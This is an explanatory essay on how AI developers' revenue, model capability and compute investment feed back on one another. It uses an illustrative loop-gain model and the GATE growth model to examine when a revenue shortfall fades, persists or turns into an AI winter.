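# Feedback loops between AI revenue, capability and investment, and the risk of a lasting downturn

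## How revenue, capability and investment depend on one another

Companies that develop large AI models spend heavily on compute, the computing power that trains models, runs research experiments and serves users. More compute helps them raise their models' capability, which researchers measure by benchmark scores or by the length of the tasks a model can complete. More capable models bring in customers, whose payments help buy more compute, creating a feedback loop.

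As long as revenue keeps up with expectations, the loop pushes spending upward. It may also run the other way. If a company earns less than it planned, it may buy less compute, so its models improve more slowly, and it may then lose more customers and the goodwill of its investors. On 4 December, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a report that revenue growth had stalled at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

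In this feedback loop, a revenue shortfall means revenue below the level that a company or its backers planned for. A company can have a shortfall even while its revenue grows, for example if it planned to triple its revenue but only doubled it.

### One dollar's trip round the loop

An AI developer uses some of its compute to answer customers' requests, which earns money at once, and the rest for research. Most of the research never reaches a product directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Developers run experiments to find better methods, and successful ones lead to algorithmic progress, meaning that the same capability takes less compute than before. The developer combines these methods with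 more compute to train a new model and releases it, and customers subscribe or pay by use. Their money first covers the bills (rented machines, electricity, salaries, contracts from earlier years). Anything left over can buy more compute, and the sales figures help persuade investors to fund the rest.

OpenAI describes its business as a loop between revenue, capability and investment. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), the company's chief financial officer, wrote: "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." Six months later, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) gave a shorter version: "Better intelligence drives broader adoption. Broader adoption supports more investment." OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* adds that usage also helps the company improve its products.

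These are a company's arguments for its own spending. Friar supports them by noting that OpenAI's compute and revenue both grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and adds that more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may be true, but compute and revenue would also have grown together if the company had rented more machines because demand was already rising. The difference matters in a downturn, because cutting compute reduces later revenue if compute creates demand, but does less harm if compute only follows it.

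Money invested in AI can also fail to come back as cash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, describes a chain that starts with capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. In its account, that spending has to become usable compute, the compute has to find paying customers, the customers have to get something of value, and the supplier has to keep part of that value as free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure. The chain breaks at the first step if a finished data centre has no grid connection, and at the last if a price war leaves the supplier with no free cash flow, even when every machine is busy and every customer is satisfied.

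A gain in capability does not guarantee an equal or immediate gain in revenue, partly because prices can fall. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, so customers must buy five times as much of its output to bring in the same revenue. They may well do so, since a lower price makes more kinds of work worth handing to AI. In announcing the cut, OpenAI also said that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped reduce the cost of serving users by 20 percent. A better model can therefore also improve a company's finances without new data centres.

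The commitment lag is the interval between promising to pay for compute and earning revenue from it. Friar writes that securing compute takes commitments years ahead, and that capacity sometimes exceeds usage and sometimes falls short of it. A developer that signs a contract in 2026 for machines that start work in 2028 is betting on its 2028 revenue, and must pay even if that revenue falls short. Friar says OpenAI tries to limit this risk by releasing capital in stages as demand appears, renting more from partners than it owns, and writing flexibility into its contracts.

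### Cash in hand and money from outside

Revenue affects investment through two channels, which behave quite differently when something goes wrong.

Revenue affects investment in two ways. First, it gives a company cash to spend, and through this channel a lost dollar of revenue reduces what the company can spend by one dollar. Second, it shapes expectations. Investors and lenders treat today's sales as evidence about sales in five years, and on that basis they provide external finance, which is money for investment that comes from shareholders and lenders instead of from revenue. OpenAI lists product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships as separate supports for its growth, and notes that adoption gives it a view of future demand as well as income.

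A revenue shortfall can greatly reduce a developer's value through the expectations channel, or barely affect it. If shareholders value the company at fifteen times its annual revenue, each dollar of missing revenue lowers its value by fifteen dollars, and it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. But if shareholders decide the shortfall was only a temporary delay, the value may hardly change.

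An episode in October 2026 almost entirely separated the effect of revenue itself from the effect of investors' expectations about it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year) was nearing $50 billion, when a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. The two figures differed because companies count sales through cloud partners differently, so OpenAI had not lost any income. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that its suppliers' shares still fell that day, CoreWeave's by 8 percent and Oracle's by 6 percent. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) ties the fall to the report. One day's fall in share prices does not mean that companies will build fewer data centres. But if investors had been counting on the larger figure, correcting it was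 enough to change the price at which these suppliers could raise money.

Big AI spenders have come to depend more on outside money. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, examines five American companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies used to fund investment from the cash their profitable businesses produced, and carried less debt than other firms. Their capital expenditure then outgrew the cash left over. They have increasingly borrowed to fill the gap, because selling new shares can be slow and expensive and dilutes existing owners, whereas debt spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it operates. Aldasoro and colleagues judge the risks to the wider financial system moderate, but conclude that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high expectations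 of earnings. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) makes a similar point about share prices in November 2026.

Companies that borrow to invest are more exposed to a revenue shortfall. A company that invests its own spare cash can slow down when cash gets scarce, but a borrower still owes interest and may need new loans just when lenders have grown nervous.

### Who spends, and who loses when a customer pays less

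AI developers often do not own the machines they train their models on. Many of these machines belong to hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own data centres and rent out compute. Others belong to specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips and have much less other business to fall back on. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, supply both groups. Some companies have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops its own models, runs them in its own data centres and sells compute to others.

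This division of labour spreads a shortfall from one company to others. A developer's payments to a cloud firm are that firm's revenue, and the cloud firm's orders are the chipmaker's revenue, so when a developer renews a contract on a smaller scale, both suppliers lose revenue. A hyperscaler with a large advertising or retail business can absorb much of the loss, but a specialist firm may not be able to. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that in the quarter to September 2026, CoreWeave got 30 percent of its revenue from one customer and Nebius got 33 percent from one customer, neither of them named in the filings. Friar counts flexibility as a strength of OpenAI's contracts, but a customer's freedom to leave exposes its supplier to the risk of unused data centres.

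Ownership also ties the companies together. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS's annual report of June 2026 drew attention to circular financing, in which a chipmaker or hyperscaler takes a stake in an AI developer and the developer commits to buying chips or compute over many years. If the developer then does worse than expected, the supplier may lose sales, and its stake is worth less. Part of the supplier's revenue also began as its own money, and the ECB warns that this makes it hard to judge how much independent demand there is.

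However, a shortfall at one developer may only mean that its customers went to a rival, which then earns the revenue and may rent the same machines. The whole loop is in trouble only if the companies together earn less than they and their backers had counted on.

### Fixed spending and spending that depends on revenue

Researchers who model AI progress treat money in two ways, and the choice largely decides what their models can say about a downturn.

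Many forecasts of AI capability take future spending as given. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, for example, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a system completes half the time. For future compute, they use OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and hold the growth rate steady after that. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's forecast, the time horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute had kept to its old trend. They don't model the possibility that systems with shorter time horizons would earn less, and so push spending below the forecast.

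*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also begins with a fixed path, on which the leading developers' investment in compute grows exponentially, but adds that this growth can persist only if revenue rises fast enough to justify the cost. The other kind of model builds in this link by making spending depend on what current systems earn. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include an economic loop in which higher output finances further research. Cunningham and colleagues first hold compute constant, then let output pay for more of it. Output can mean the income of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI firm, and they think the loop is clearly already operating for the single firm. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, details how investment becomes usable compute and how that compute increases capability.

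In such models, the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that one percent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 percent, and one percent more capability raises revenue by 1.2 percent. If spending moves in proportion to revenue, one percent more compute leads to 0.6 percent more spending on compute. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a low one at any step weakens the whole loop, even if the others are high.

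Growth models of this kind were built to study acceleration, which limits what they can show about a downturn. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive assumes that investment moves one for one with output, so a firm that earns one percent less invests one percent less. This roughly matches the cash channel, but it leaves out lenders who refuse to renew loans and shareholders who take one bad quarter as a sign of lasting decline. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which is one reason they leave the economic loops out of their main calibration. If the economic loops are slow, a poor year for revenue may take a long time to result in weaker AI models, and recovery through better models may take just as long.

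### Three paths after a shortfall

In the years after a shortfall, spending could follow one of three paths. In an AI winter, funding and activity contract and stay low for years. The name comes from earlier collapses in the field. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models booms and busts in the spread of new technology, cites expert systems, rule-based programs whose market collapsed after they performed worse than expected. In a temporary dip, spending falls or levels off, then grows again at its earlier rate. On a slower growth path, spending keeps rising, but at a permanently lower rate.

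The figures below are invented and show annual industry spending as an index. The old trend is growth of 50 percent a year, and the shortfall comes just after year 0.

| Path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 |
| Slower growth path (20 percent a year) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 |
| Temporary dip | 100 | 90 | 135 | 203 | 304 |
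| AI winter | 100 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

In year 1 the dip looks worse than the slower path, and an observer could easily take it for the first year of a winter. By year 3 spending in the dip is higher than on the slower path, but in year 4 it is still only about three fifths of the old trend, because returning to the earlier growth rate does not recover the growth already lost. Real data would be harder to interpret than the table. Contracts signed before the shortfall keep spending up for a while, so a winter could begin with a year or two of record construction. Chips also tend to give more computing power per dollar over time, so a flat budget still buys more compute each year, and a winter in spending could be milder for research.

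Growth can slow without a revenue shortfall. The OpenAI forecast that Whitfill and colleagues used already had compute growing more slowly towards the end of the decade, and no company can keep multiplying its spending forever. To attribute a slowdown to disappointing revenue, one has to show that spending fell below what the companies had planned.

Which path follows depends largely on the loop gain, the fraction of a disturbance to revenue growth that returns as a further disturbance after one pass through the loop. Heavy reliance on nervous lenders would raise the gain. Algorithmic progress that continues on a smaller budget would lower it, provided customers pay for the improvement. The commitment lag determines how long each pass takes, and therefore how much a company has promised to spend before it learns that the revenue is not coming.

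## A worked example: when a shortfall fades and when it grows

After a bad year for revenue, the shortfall may shrink or grow with each pass through the feedback loop. A small model shows what determines which happens. It treats the AI industry as a single company and uses invented numbers, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

The model measures growth in doublings per year. Revenue that quadruples in a year grows by two doublings, and revenue that halves grows by minus one. Growth in successive years then adds up instead of multiplying, so one doubling followed by two makes three, which is eightfold growth.

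Three equations make up the model:

- Capability growth = a + β × spending growth
- Revenue growth = η × capability growth
- Spending growth = trend spending growth + θ × (last year's revenue growth − trend revenue growth)

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Doublings of capability that arrive each year even if spending stays flat, from better methods and cheaper chips | 1 |
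| β (beta) | Doublings of capability from each doubling of spending | 0.5 |
| η (eta) | Doublings of revenue from each doubling of capability | 1 |
| θ (theta) | Change in spending growth, in doublings, when last year's revenue growth missed or beat its trend by one doubling | 1 |

With these values the company can quadruple every year. Two doublings of spending add one doubling of capability, and *a* adds another. Capability and revenue therefore both grow by two doublings, which is enough to keep spending growing at the same rate. Fourfold growth keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is faster than the roughly threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI firms' revenue.

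The starting value of a is not extreme either. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of methods raises capability as much as doubling training compute. On that assumption, and ignoring cheaper chips, efficiency must rise fourfold a year for capability to double every year. The estimates they collect of this yearly gain range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on model scale and which parts of training are covered.

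### Deriving the loop gain

Suppose revenue growth comes in one doubling below trend. The next year, spending growth is θ doublings below its own trend. Capability growth then falls short by β × θ, since a has not changed, and revenue growth falls short by η × β × θ. The loop gain, G, is therefore

G = β × η × θ

Each year's departure from trend is G times the previous year's. If G is below 1, the dip is temporary and growth recovers. If G is exactly 1, the same shortfall repeats every year, and the company stays on a slower growth path. If G is above 1, the shortfall grows, and the company is heading for an AI winter.

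The formula multiplies a loop's elasticities to get its strength, as Cunningham and colleagues do for every loop in their model. β and η are elasticities because a ratio of doublings is also a ratio of small percentage changes. The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model is also 1, but it marks the point above which progress would speed up by itself with outside inputs held fixed. In their condition, the loop through revenue and training compute contributes η × β. θ doesn't appear because they link investment to output one for one, which amounts to setting θ at 1, whereas a model of a downturn has to let θ vary.

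Nobody agrees on how to measure capability, but the calculation can still use "doublings of capability" because the unit cancels out. On a scale built from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure that merges many benchmarks into a single score, Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability to compute at about 6.5, thirteen times the β used here. But a doubling on such a scale would be a much smaller step, worth much less revenue. If β is thirteen times as large only because of the unit, η is one thirteenth as large, and G stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the same algebra applies here.

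### Steady financiers: growth recovers but the lost revenue does not

Suppose revenue has been quadrupling every year, but in year 1 it only doubles because an expensive new model disappoints customers. That is a shortfall of one doubling. At the starting values G is 0.5, so each year's shortfall is half the previous year's. Revenue grows 2.8-fold in year 2, 3.4-fold in year 3 and 3.7-fold in year 4, and its growth continues back towards fourfold.

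Revenue never catches up with its old path. The lost doublings are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, so revenue ends up at a quarter of that path. Without the feedback loop, it would have ended up at half. For any G below 1, the total number of lost doublings is 1/(1 − G) times the original shortfall.

If revenue grows fourfold each year, falling to a quarter of the old path amounts to a one-year delay. A company that expected $200 billion of revenue in 2030 would earn it in 2031. A patient shareholder might accept the delay, but a lender whose loan falls due in 2030 would find that the company had only $50 billion of revenue that year. The faster an industry grows, the shorter the delay from a given proportional loss. In an industry growing by 50 percent a year, the same fall to a quarter would mean a delay of almost three and a half years.

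Economists have argued for decades about whether whole economies behave like this. In the textbook account, output falls below a trend line in a recession and later returns to it. Campbell and Mankiw (1987), in *Are Output Fluctuations Transitory?*, tested that account on quarterly American output from 1947 to 1985. They modelled growth instead of the level, then added up all the later effects on growth to get the lasting effect on the level, which is the same sum that 1/(1 − G) gives. In most versions of their model, output one percent below expectations lowered the long-run forecast by 1.3 to 1.9 percent. Loop gains between 0.23 and 0.47 would produce those multiples. A series going back to 1869 showed much less persistence, but they distrusted the data from before 1929.

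Evidence from other countries also points to lasting losses. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) found that after all types of recession, growth returns to its long-run rate without rising above it, so output stays below its old path. They put the lasting loss of output at about 10 percent after a banking crisis, and 15 percent when a balance-of-payments crisis comes with it. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant one after financial crises. A national economy is only loosely comparable to an industry that has been tripling its revenue, but these results make it risky to assume that an industry will regain its old path once its growth recovers.

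The model's smooth recovery also hides a funding problem. In year 1 revenue only doubles, but spending still quadruples because the company set its budget before revenue fell short. If the two were equal beforehand, spending is now twice revenue, and outsiders have to fund half of it. The gap shrinks to 19 percent of revenue by year 3 and eventually disappears.

More patient financiers would reduce the shortfall. With θ at 0.5, revenue would lose only 1.3 doublings in total, but financiers would have to fund spending that stayed about 60 percent higher relative to revenue than before.

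### Nervous financiers: the shortfall grows

Now suppose financiers overreact, cutting spending growth by three doublings for every doubling by which revenue growth misses its trend. Then θ is 3 and G is 1.5. The same disappointing product now makes revenue growth miss its trend by 1 doubling in year 1, 1.5 in year 2 and 2.25 in year 3. Revenue doubles in the first year, grows by 41 percent in the second and shrinks by 16 percent in the third.

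Spending collapses before revenue does. It halves in year 2, while revenue is still growing faster than in most industries, and falls by a further 82 percent in year 3. In this model, revenue shrinks only if spending falls by more than three quarters in a single year, because better methods alone double capability every year.

The equations are less reliable at figures this extreme. Research into better methods also uses compute, so *a* would probably fall along with the budget. The formula also has capability shrinking in year 3, but a trained model does not get worse when its developer runs short of money. If capability stays flat instead, revenue does too, at least until prices fall. Spending still keeps collapsing, because flat revenue falls another two doublings behind the old trend each year.

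A shortfall grows when the gain, G, is above 1, which happens when financiers react strongly enough that θ is greater than 1/(β × η). At the starting values that means a θ above 2, and if β were only 0.25, θ would have to exceed 4. If the old trend was steady, one bad year can start a contraction that feeds on itself only if spending growth falls by more than revenue growth did. A steady trend requires β × η to be below 1, since otherwise spending that just kept pace with revenue would make growth speed up every year. G is therefore below 1 when θ is 1, that is, when spending growth falls only as much as revenue growth did.

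A high θ would also magnify good news. With G at 1.5, a year that was one doubling above trend would be followed by a year 1.5 doublings above it, then one 2.25 above. An industry like that could not have had a steady trend, because the first surprise in either direction would have ended it. An AI winter is therefore plausible only if financiers respond moderately in ordinary years and much more strongly in bad ones.

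### A burst of algorithmic progress

New methods could interrupt either sequence. In the case with steady financiers, suppose researchers find algorithms in year 2 that add one extra doubling of capability. The earlier shortfall takes half a doubling off that year's revenue growth, but the discovery adds a full doubling, so revenue grows 5.7-fold, half a doubling above trend.

| Revenue growth over the year | Old trend | Steady financiers | Nervous financiers | Steady financiers with an algorithmic burst |
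|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Year 2 | 4× | 2.8× | 1.4× | 5.7× |
| Year 3 | 4× | 3.4× | 0.84× | 4.8× |
| Year 4 | 4× | 3.7× | 0.39× | 4.4× |
| Revenue in year 4, as a share of the old path | 100% | 27% | 0.4% | 92% |

In this case revenue returns to its old path, because the loop doubles the benefit of the discovery just as it doubled the harm from the shortfall, and the two cancel. But the discovery has to be very large. If better methods and more compute are interchangeable, an extra doubling of capability takes a fourfold gain in efficiency on top of the usual fourfold. That makes sixteenfold in a year, which is above the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect. An extra half doubling is easier to imagine, since it takes an eightfold gain in total. It would bring growth back to fourfold at once but leave revenue at half its old path.

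With nervous financiers, an extra doubling in year 2 does not stop the contraction. It reduces that year's departure from 1.5 doublings to 0.5, but the departure then grows to 0.75 in year 3 and 1.1 in year 4. To stop the contraction, researchers would have to find 1.5 extra doublings in year 2, or 2.25 in year 3. With steady financiers, the discovery needed to restore growth gets smaller each year.

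### Longer lags and fixed debts

In the model, spending can respond within a year, but large projects take longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that renting chips adds almost nothing to the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it, while building a data centre adds one to two years and building a new chip factory adds four to five. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

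If spending took two years to respond instead of one, G would not change. With steady financiers, the company would still lose two doublings of revenue, but over more years. Nervous financiers would still cause a contraction, but revenue would first shrink in year 5 instead of year 3, leaving more time for a discovery.

Benjamin Todd relies on this extra time when discussing the effects of an AI crash. In *AI stocks could crash*, Todd (2024) warned that investors might sell if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year, even if capability was still advancing. A reader later argued to Todd that falling investment would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Todd answered that past investment had already secured much of the coming growth in compute. A cut in investment might take a couple of years to slow AI, and by then new advances might have brought investors back.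 The reader changed their mind about the danger of a loop.

The argument works only if someone funds the gap between spending and revenue during the delay. If spending and revenue both start at 1 and spending responds after one year, it reaches 8 in year 2 while revenue is 5.7, a gap of 2.3. If spending responds after two years, it reaches 16 while revenue is 8. The longer delay gives researchers more time, but it also makes the gap more than three times as large. Epoch AI expects investors to protect themselves by expanding in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and checking the returns before they commit to the next step. That would limit the gap they have to fund, but it would also slow the growth of compute in good times.

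A large bill matters because debt can raise θ even without a panic. Imagine a company with revenue of 100 that owes 60 in interest and repayments and spends the other 40 on compute. If revenue comes in at 90, the company still owes 60 and has only 30 left for compute. A 10 percent shortfall in revenue therefore cuts compute spending by 25 percent, which makes θ about 2.5, enough to push G above 1 at the starting values of β and η. If the 60 were payments on compute contracts instead, the company would still get compute for that money, and its total compute would fall by only 10 percent. New equity would not raise θ in this way, because it carries no fixed payments.

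In practice θ might jump at some threshold, because a company can cover a small miss from its cash reserves, while a large one breaks a loan condition or closes the bond market to the company. Suppose θ is 1 for misses of up to 0.75 of a doubling and 3 for anything larger. A miss of half a doubling fades, with a total loss of one doubling. A miss of a whole doubling, twice as large, sets off the contraction instead.

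A threshold also makes recovery easier. In this version, a discovery that adds an extra doubling of capability in year 2 reduces the shortfall to half a doubling, which is below the threshold, so the shortfall then fades. The same discovery was not enough for a recovery when financiers were nervous about misses of every size.

### A floor under spending and a ceiling on demand

Hyperscalers with other income could keep buying chips after a bad year for AI. If they never let total spending fall, nervous financiers can at most hold it flat, and better methods still double capability each year. Revenue then doubles annually instead of quadrupling, so what would have been an AI winter becomes a period of slower revenue growth.

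That path would be hard to sustain. If spending and revenue were equal before the shortfall, revenue would be four times spending by year 4, and few lenders would keep refusing money to such a business just because it had once grown faster. The model assumes that lenders compare revenue with the old trend forever, which is no longer believable at this point.

Todd once put more weight on the floor, noting that hyperscalers' revenues do not swing much with the business cycle. In the exchange with the reader, Todd gave it less weight because capital expenditure and borrowing had grown.

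Financiers could also become permanently more cautious without panicking. *Finance and AI Timelines* concludes that progress would be much slower if money for data centres had to come from companies' own growth instead of from venture capital. If financiers in the model take half a doubling off spending growth every year, whatever revenue does, and everything else is at its starting value, spending growth settles at twofold a year and revenue growth at 2.8-fold. G is still 0.5, but it measures how a single disturbance fades, and this one recurs every year.

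Demand can cause the same kind of lasting slowdown. The boom-and-bust model in *Toward a new AI winter?* assumes logistic demand, which grows quickly at first and then more slowly as it nears a ceiling. Near a ceiling, each further gain in capability brings in less revenue, so η falls. If η drops from 1 to 0.5 and stays there, revenue grows twofold in year 1, 1.7-fold in year 2 and close to 1.6-fold a year from then on.

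The first of those years looks exactly like the first year of the temporary dip. The two paths don't separate until year 2, when growth is 1.7-fold in one and 2.8-fold in the other. A company whose growth rate halves could not tell from revenue alone whether a product had failed or its market was filling up.

A lower η weakens the loop but does not make the company safe. With η at 0.5 and nervous financiers, G is 0.75, which is below the threshold, but revenue still shrinks by about a fifth in year 3 because weak demand disappoints the financiers every year.

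### Which parameter each side disputes

People who disagree about an AI downturn often agree that the loop exists and differ, without saying so, over one of its parameters.

People who doubt that customers will adopt AI quickly are disputing the value of η. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) argues that diffusion, not capability, is the binding constraint, and that "adoption happens at human speed." On this view, a better model may do little for next year's sales. The missing revenue may arrive later if η is low only because organisations need time to reorganise, but the slower growth is permanent if customers will never have much use for further gains in capability. *The AI Investment Cycle* leans towards the first, more hopeful reading for data centres and networks, which it expects to outlast many of the firms that paid for them.

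A second disagreement is over how much of AI's progress depends on money. Todd's correspondent thought AI was unusually sensitive to investment, which means a high β. Whitfill and colleagues go further by making time-horizon growth proportional to compute growth, so a is effectively zero in their forecast. For two doublings of spending a year to produce two doublings of capability, β must then be 1. With η and θ also at 1, G is exactly 1, and after a single bad year revenue would double every year indefinitely instead of quadrupling.

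a does not appear in the formula for G, but it matters indirectly. For any given record of past progress, the less of it that came from a, the more must have come from spending. Those who expect AI to take over AI research are in effect predicting that a will rise. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research, and an a that rose fast enough could make up for a shortfall before the financing ran out.

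Those who fear a financial crash are mostly making a claim about θ. Competition may keep θ low. *The AI Investment Cycle* compares the spending race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which it is rational for each firm to invest even if the firms together invest too much. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep spending after a disappointing year, because its rivals might. Its lenders don't share that reason, and a firm that depends on them may be unable to keep spending without their support. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, not revenue, pays for most of what AI labs spend. They also say that researchers still need figures on how labs' financing costs respond to changes in capability.

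## Growth models in which AI output pays for more compute

The worked example assumed that financiers always change spending by a set amount the year after revenue growth misses its trend. Growth economists usually derive spending from what an investor wants and knows. An investor who looks far enough ahead may keep spending through a bad year, because chips bought now will earn most of their return later.

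*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, applies this approach to AI. It covers the whole world economy but contains no AI companies, lenders or shareholders. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides all the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital.

### From investment to output and back

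The planner can spend on AI by buying chips, by paying for research into better chips, or by paying for research into better software. All of these add to effective compute:

Effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations that AI chips can perform in a year. Software efficiency rises with algorithmic progress, and doubling it helps the planner as much as doubling the number of chips. Over time:

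Growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency − depreciation + new chips as a share of the existing stock

Depreciation is 30 percent a year by default. Better software improves every chip already running, whereas a better chip design improves only chips bought afterward. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thought this distinction was critical and knew of no earlier work that had made it.

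Under the growth equation, if the planner cut chip spending to zero, effective compute would still grow as long as software improved by more than 30 percent a year. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, effective compute would grow by roughly 25 to 85 percent a year even as the stock of chips shrank. Someone would still have to pay for the software research, and the model leaves out the chance that researchers who are short of chips find fewer improvements.

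Research follows a rule of its own, with the same form for chips and for software:

Growth of efficiency = k × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here k is a constant, a positive φ means that ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and a λ below 1 means that doubling the budget less than doubles the pace. For chip research, Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14. At that value, halving the budget would at first slow the growth of chip efficiency by only about 9 percent.

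The planner next divides effective compute between training models and running them. Training automates nothing new until it passes a threshold, after which each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of the world's tasks, until AI can do all of them. By default, full automation takes 10^36.5 effective operations of training, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Running models for longer on each task can make up part of the gap. The rest of the compute runs "digital workers", copies of AI models that do the automated tasks.

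Human and digital workers together supply effective labour, L, which produces output with the help of ordinary capital, K, and things in fixed supply such as land, F:

Output = L^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

The exponents α and μ set how much capital and land matter. L measures effective labour rather than headcount, because tasks depend on one another and those that only people can do limit how much the rest contribute. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and the planner has unlimited digital workers for them. At the default setting, effective labour rises only 2.9-fold if people stay in their old jobs, and 5.8-fold if the displaced half move to the remaining tasks. Extra compute is therefore worth less and less until AI can do the remaining tasks too.

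Output then closes the loop, because it has to cover all of the planner's spending:

Consumption + chips + chip research + software research + other capital ≤ output

### Spending before the returns arrive

The planner chooses the whole path of spending to maximise total well-being, which is the sum over all future years t of e^(−(r − n)t) × u(c). Here r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, n is the population growth rate, and u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consumption c. Each extra dollar of consumption adds less well-being than the one before, so the planner won't cut consumption severely today to make later generations rich. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold, including that AI will one day be able to do every task.

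A chip is worth buying if the later consumption it makes possible outweighs the consumption people give up now. AI's current revenue barely affects this comparison, so the planner spends heavily before AI produces much of value. In the article that launched *GATE*, compute investment could exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The major AI firms actually spent around $200 billion in 2024.

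Potlogea and Ho explain the figure by how much AI could earn. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that, so it is worth spending heavily to get such AI sooner. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could just as well be evidence against the model, and they acknowledge that investors may see obstacles it omits, such as future regulation, taxes on AI profits or the cost of robots for physical work.

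The growth forecasts are a reason to lean towards the second reading. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, a figure that the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out and that Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model overshoots actual investment by a factor of more than a hundred, so it can't be used to estimate how deep a downturn would be, but it may still help show which way spending would move and why.

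One thing that does restrain the planner is the cost of expanding quickly. Chip factories take about two years to build, and a buyer in a hurry has to pay a premium. If x is the year's new chips as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the ordinary price by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x

Replacing the 30 percent of chips that wear out costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. Increasing the stock by half costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, and doubling it in a year costs ten times.

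When costs rise this steeply, it is cheaper to buy chips gradually. If the planner spreads the doubling over two years, buying half the new chips in each, the multiple falls from ten to about three (ignoring depreciation). Steeply rising costs also soften the effect of an industry-wide spending cut. When purchases are doubling the stock every year, halving spending reduces the number of new chips by only about a quarter, because the cut removes the most overpriced orders. Catching up quickly afterwards would be expensive, though, so a dip in spending could leave compute below its old path for some time. These results depend on how steeply costs rise, and Golub counted the cost assumptions among the model's controversial ones.

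### What doubt does to the spending path

An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about the maximum share of tasks that AI can ever do. The user chooses several possible ceilings and gives each a probability, and the planner picks the spending that does best on average. The possibilities look identical until AI reaches the lowest ceiling, so the planner learns nothing before then about which is true. When AI passes a ceiling, the planner rules it out and makes a new plan.

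The documentation from Epoch AI gives an example. Investors start with a 50 percent chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it can do at most 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it can do everything. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they put the chances of the remaining two ceilings at 55 and 45 percent. (The formula in *GATE* would give 60 and 40, because it scales up the surviving probabilities in proportion.)

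Potlogea and Ho modeled investment when AI is equally likely to stall at 30 percent of tasks or go on to do all of them. They also lowered the payoff to research, to represent firms that cannot capture the full benefit of their discoveries. The lower payoff alone barely changed first-year investment. Adding the chance of a stall cut it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, a drop of a bit more than a third.

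That is a large cut, but it doesn't lead to further cuts, because the planner knows why spending is lower and doesn't treat slower progress on a smaller budget as a further bad sign. Lenders who see a company cutting back may well treat its slower progress that way.

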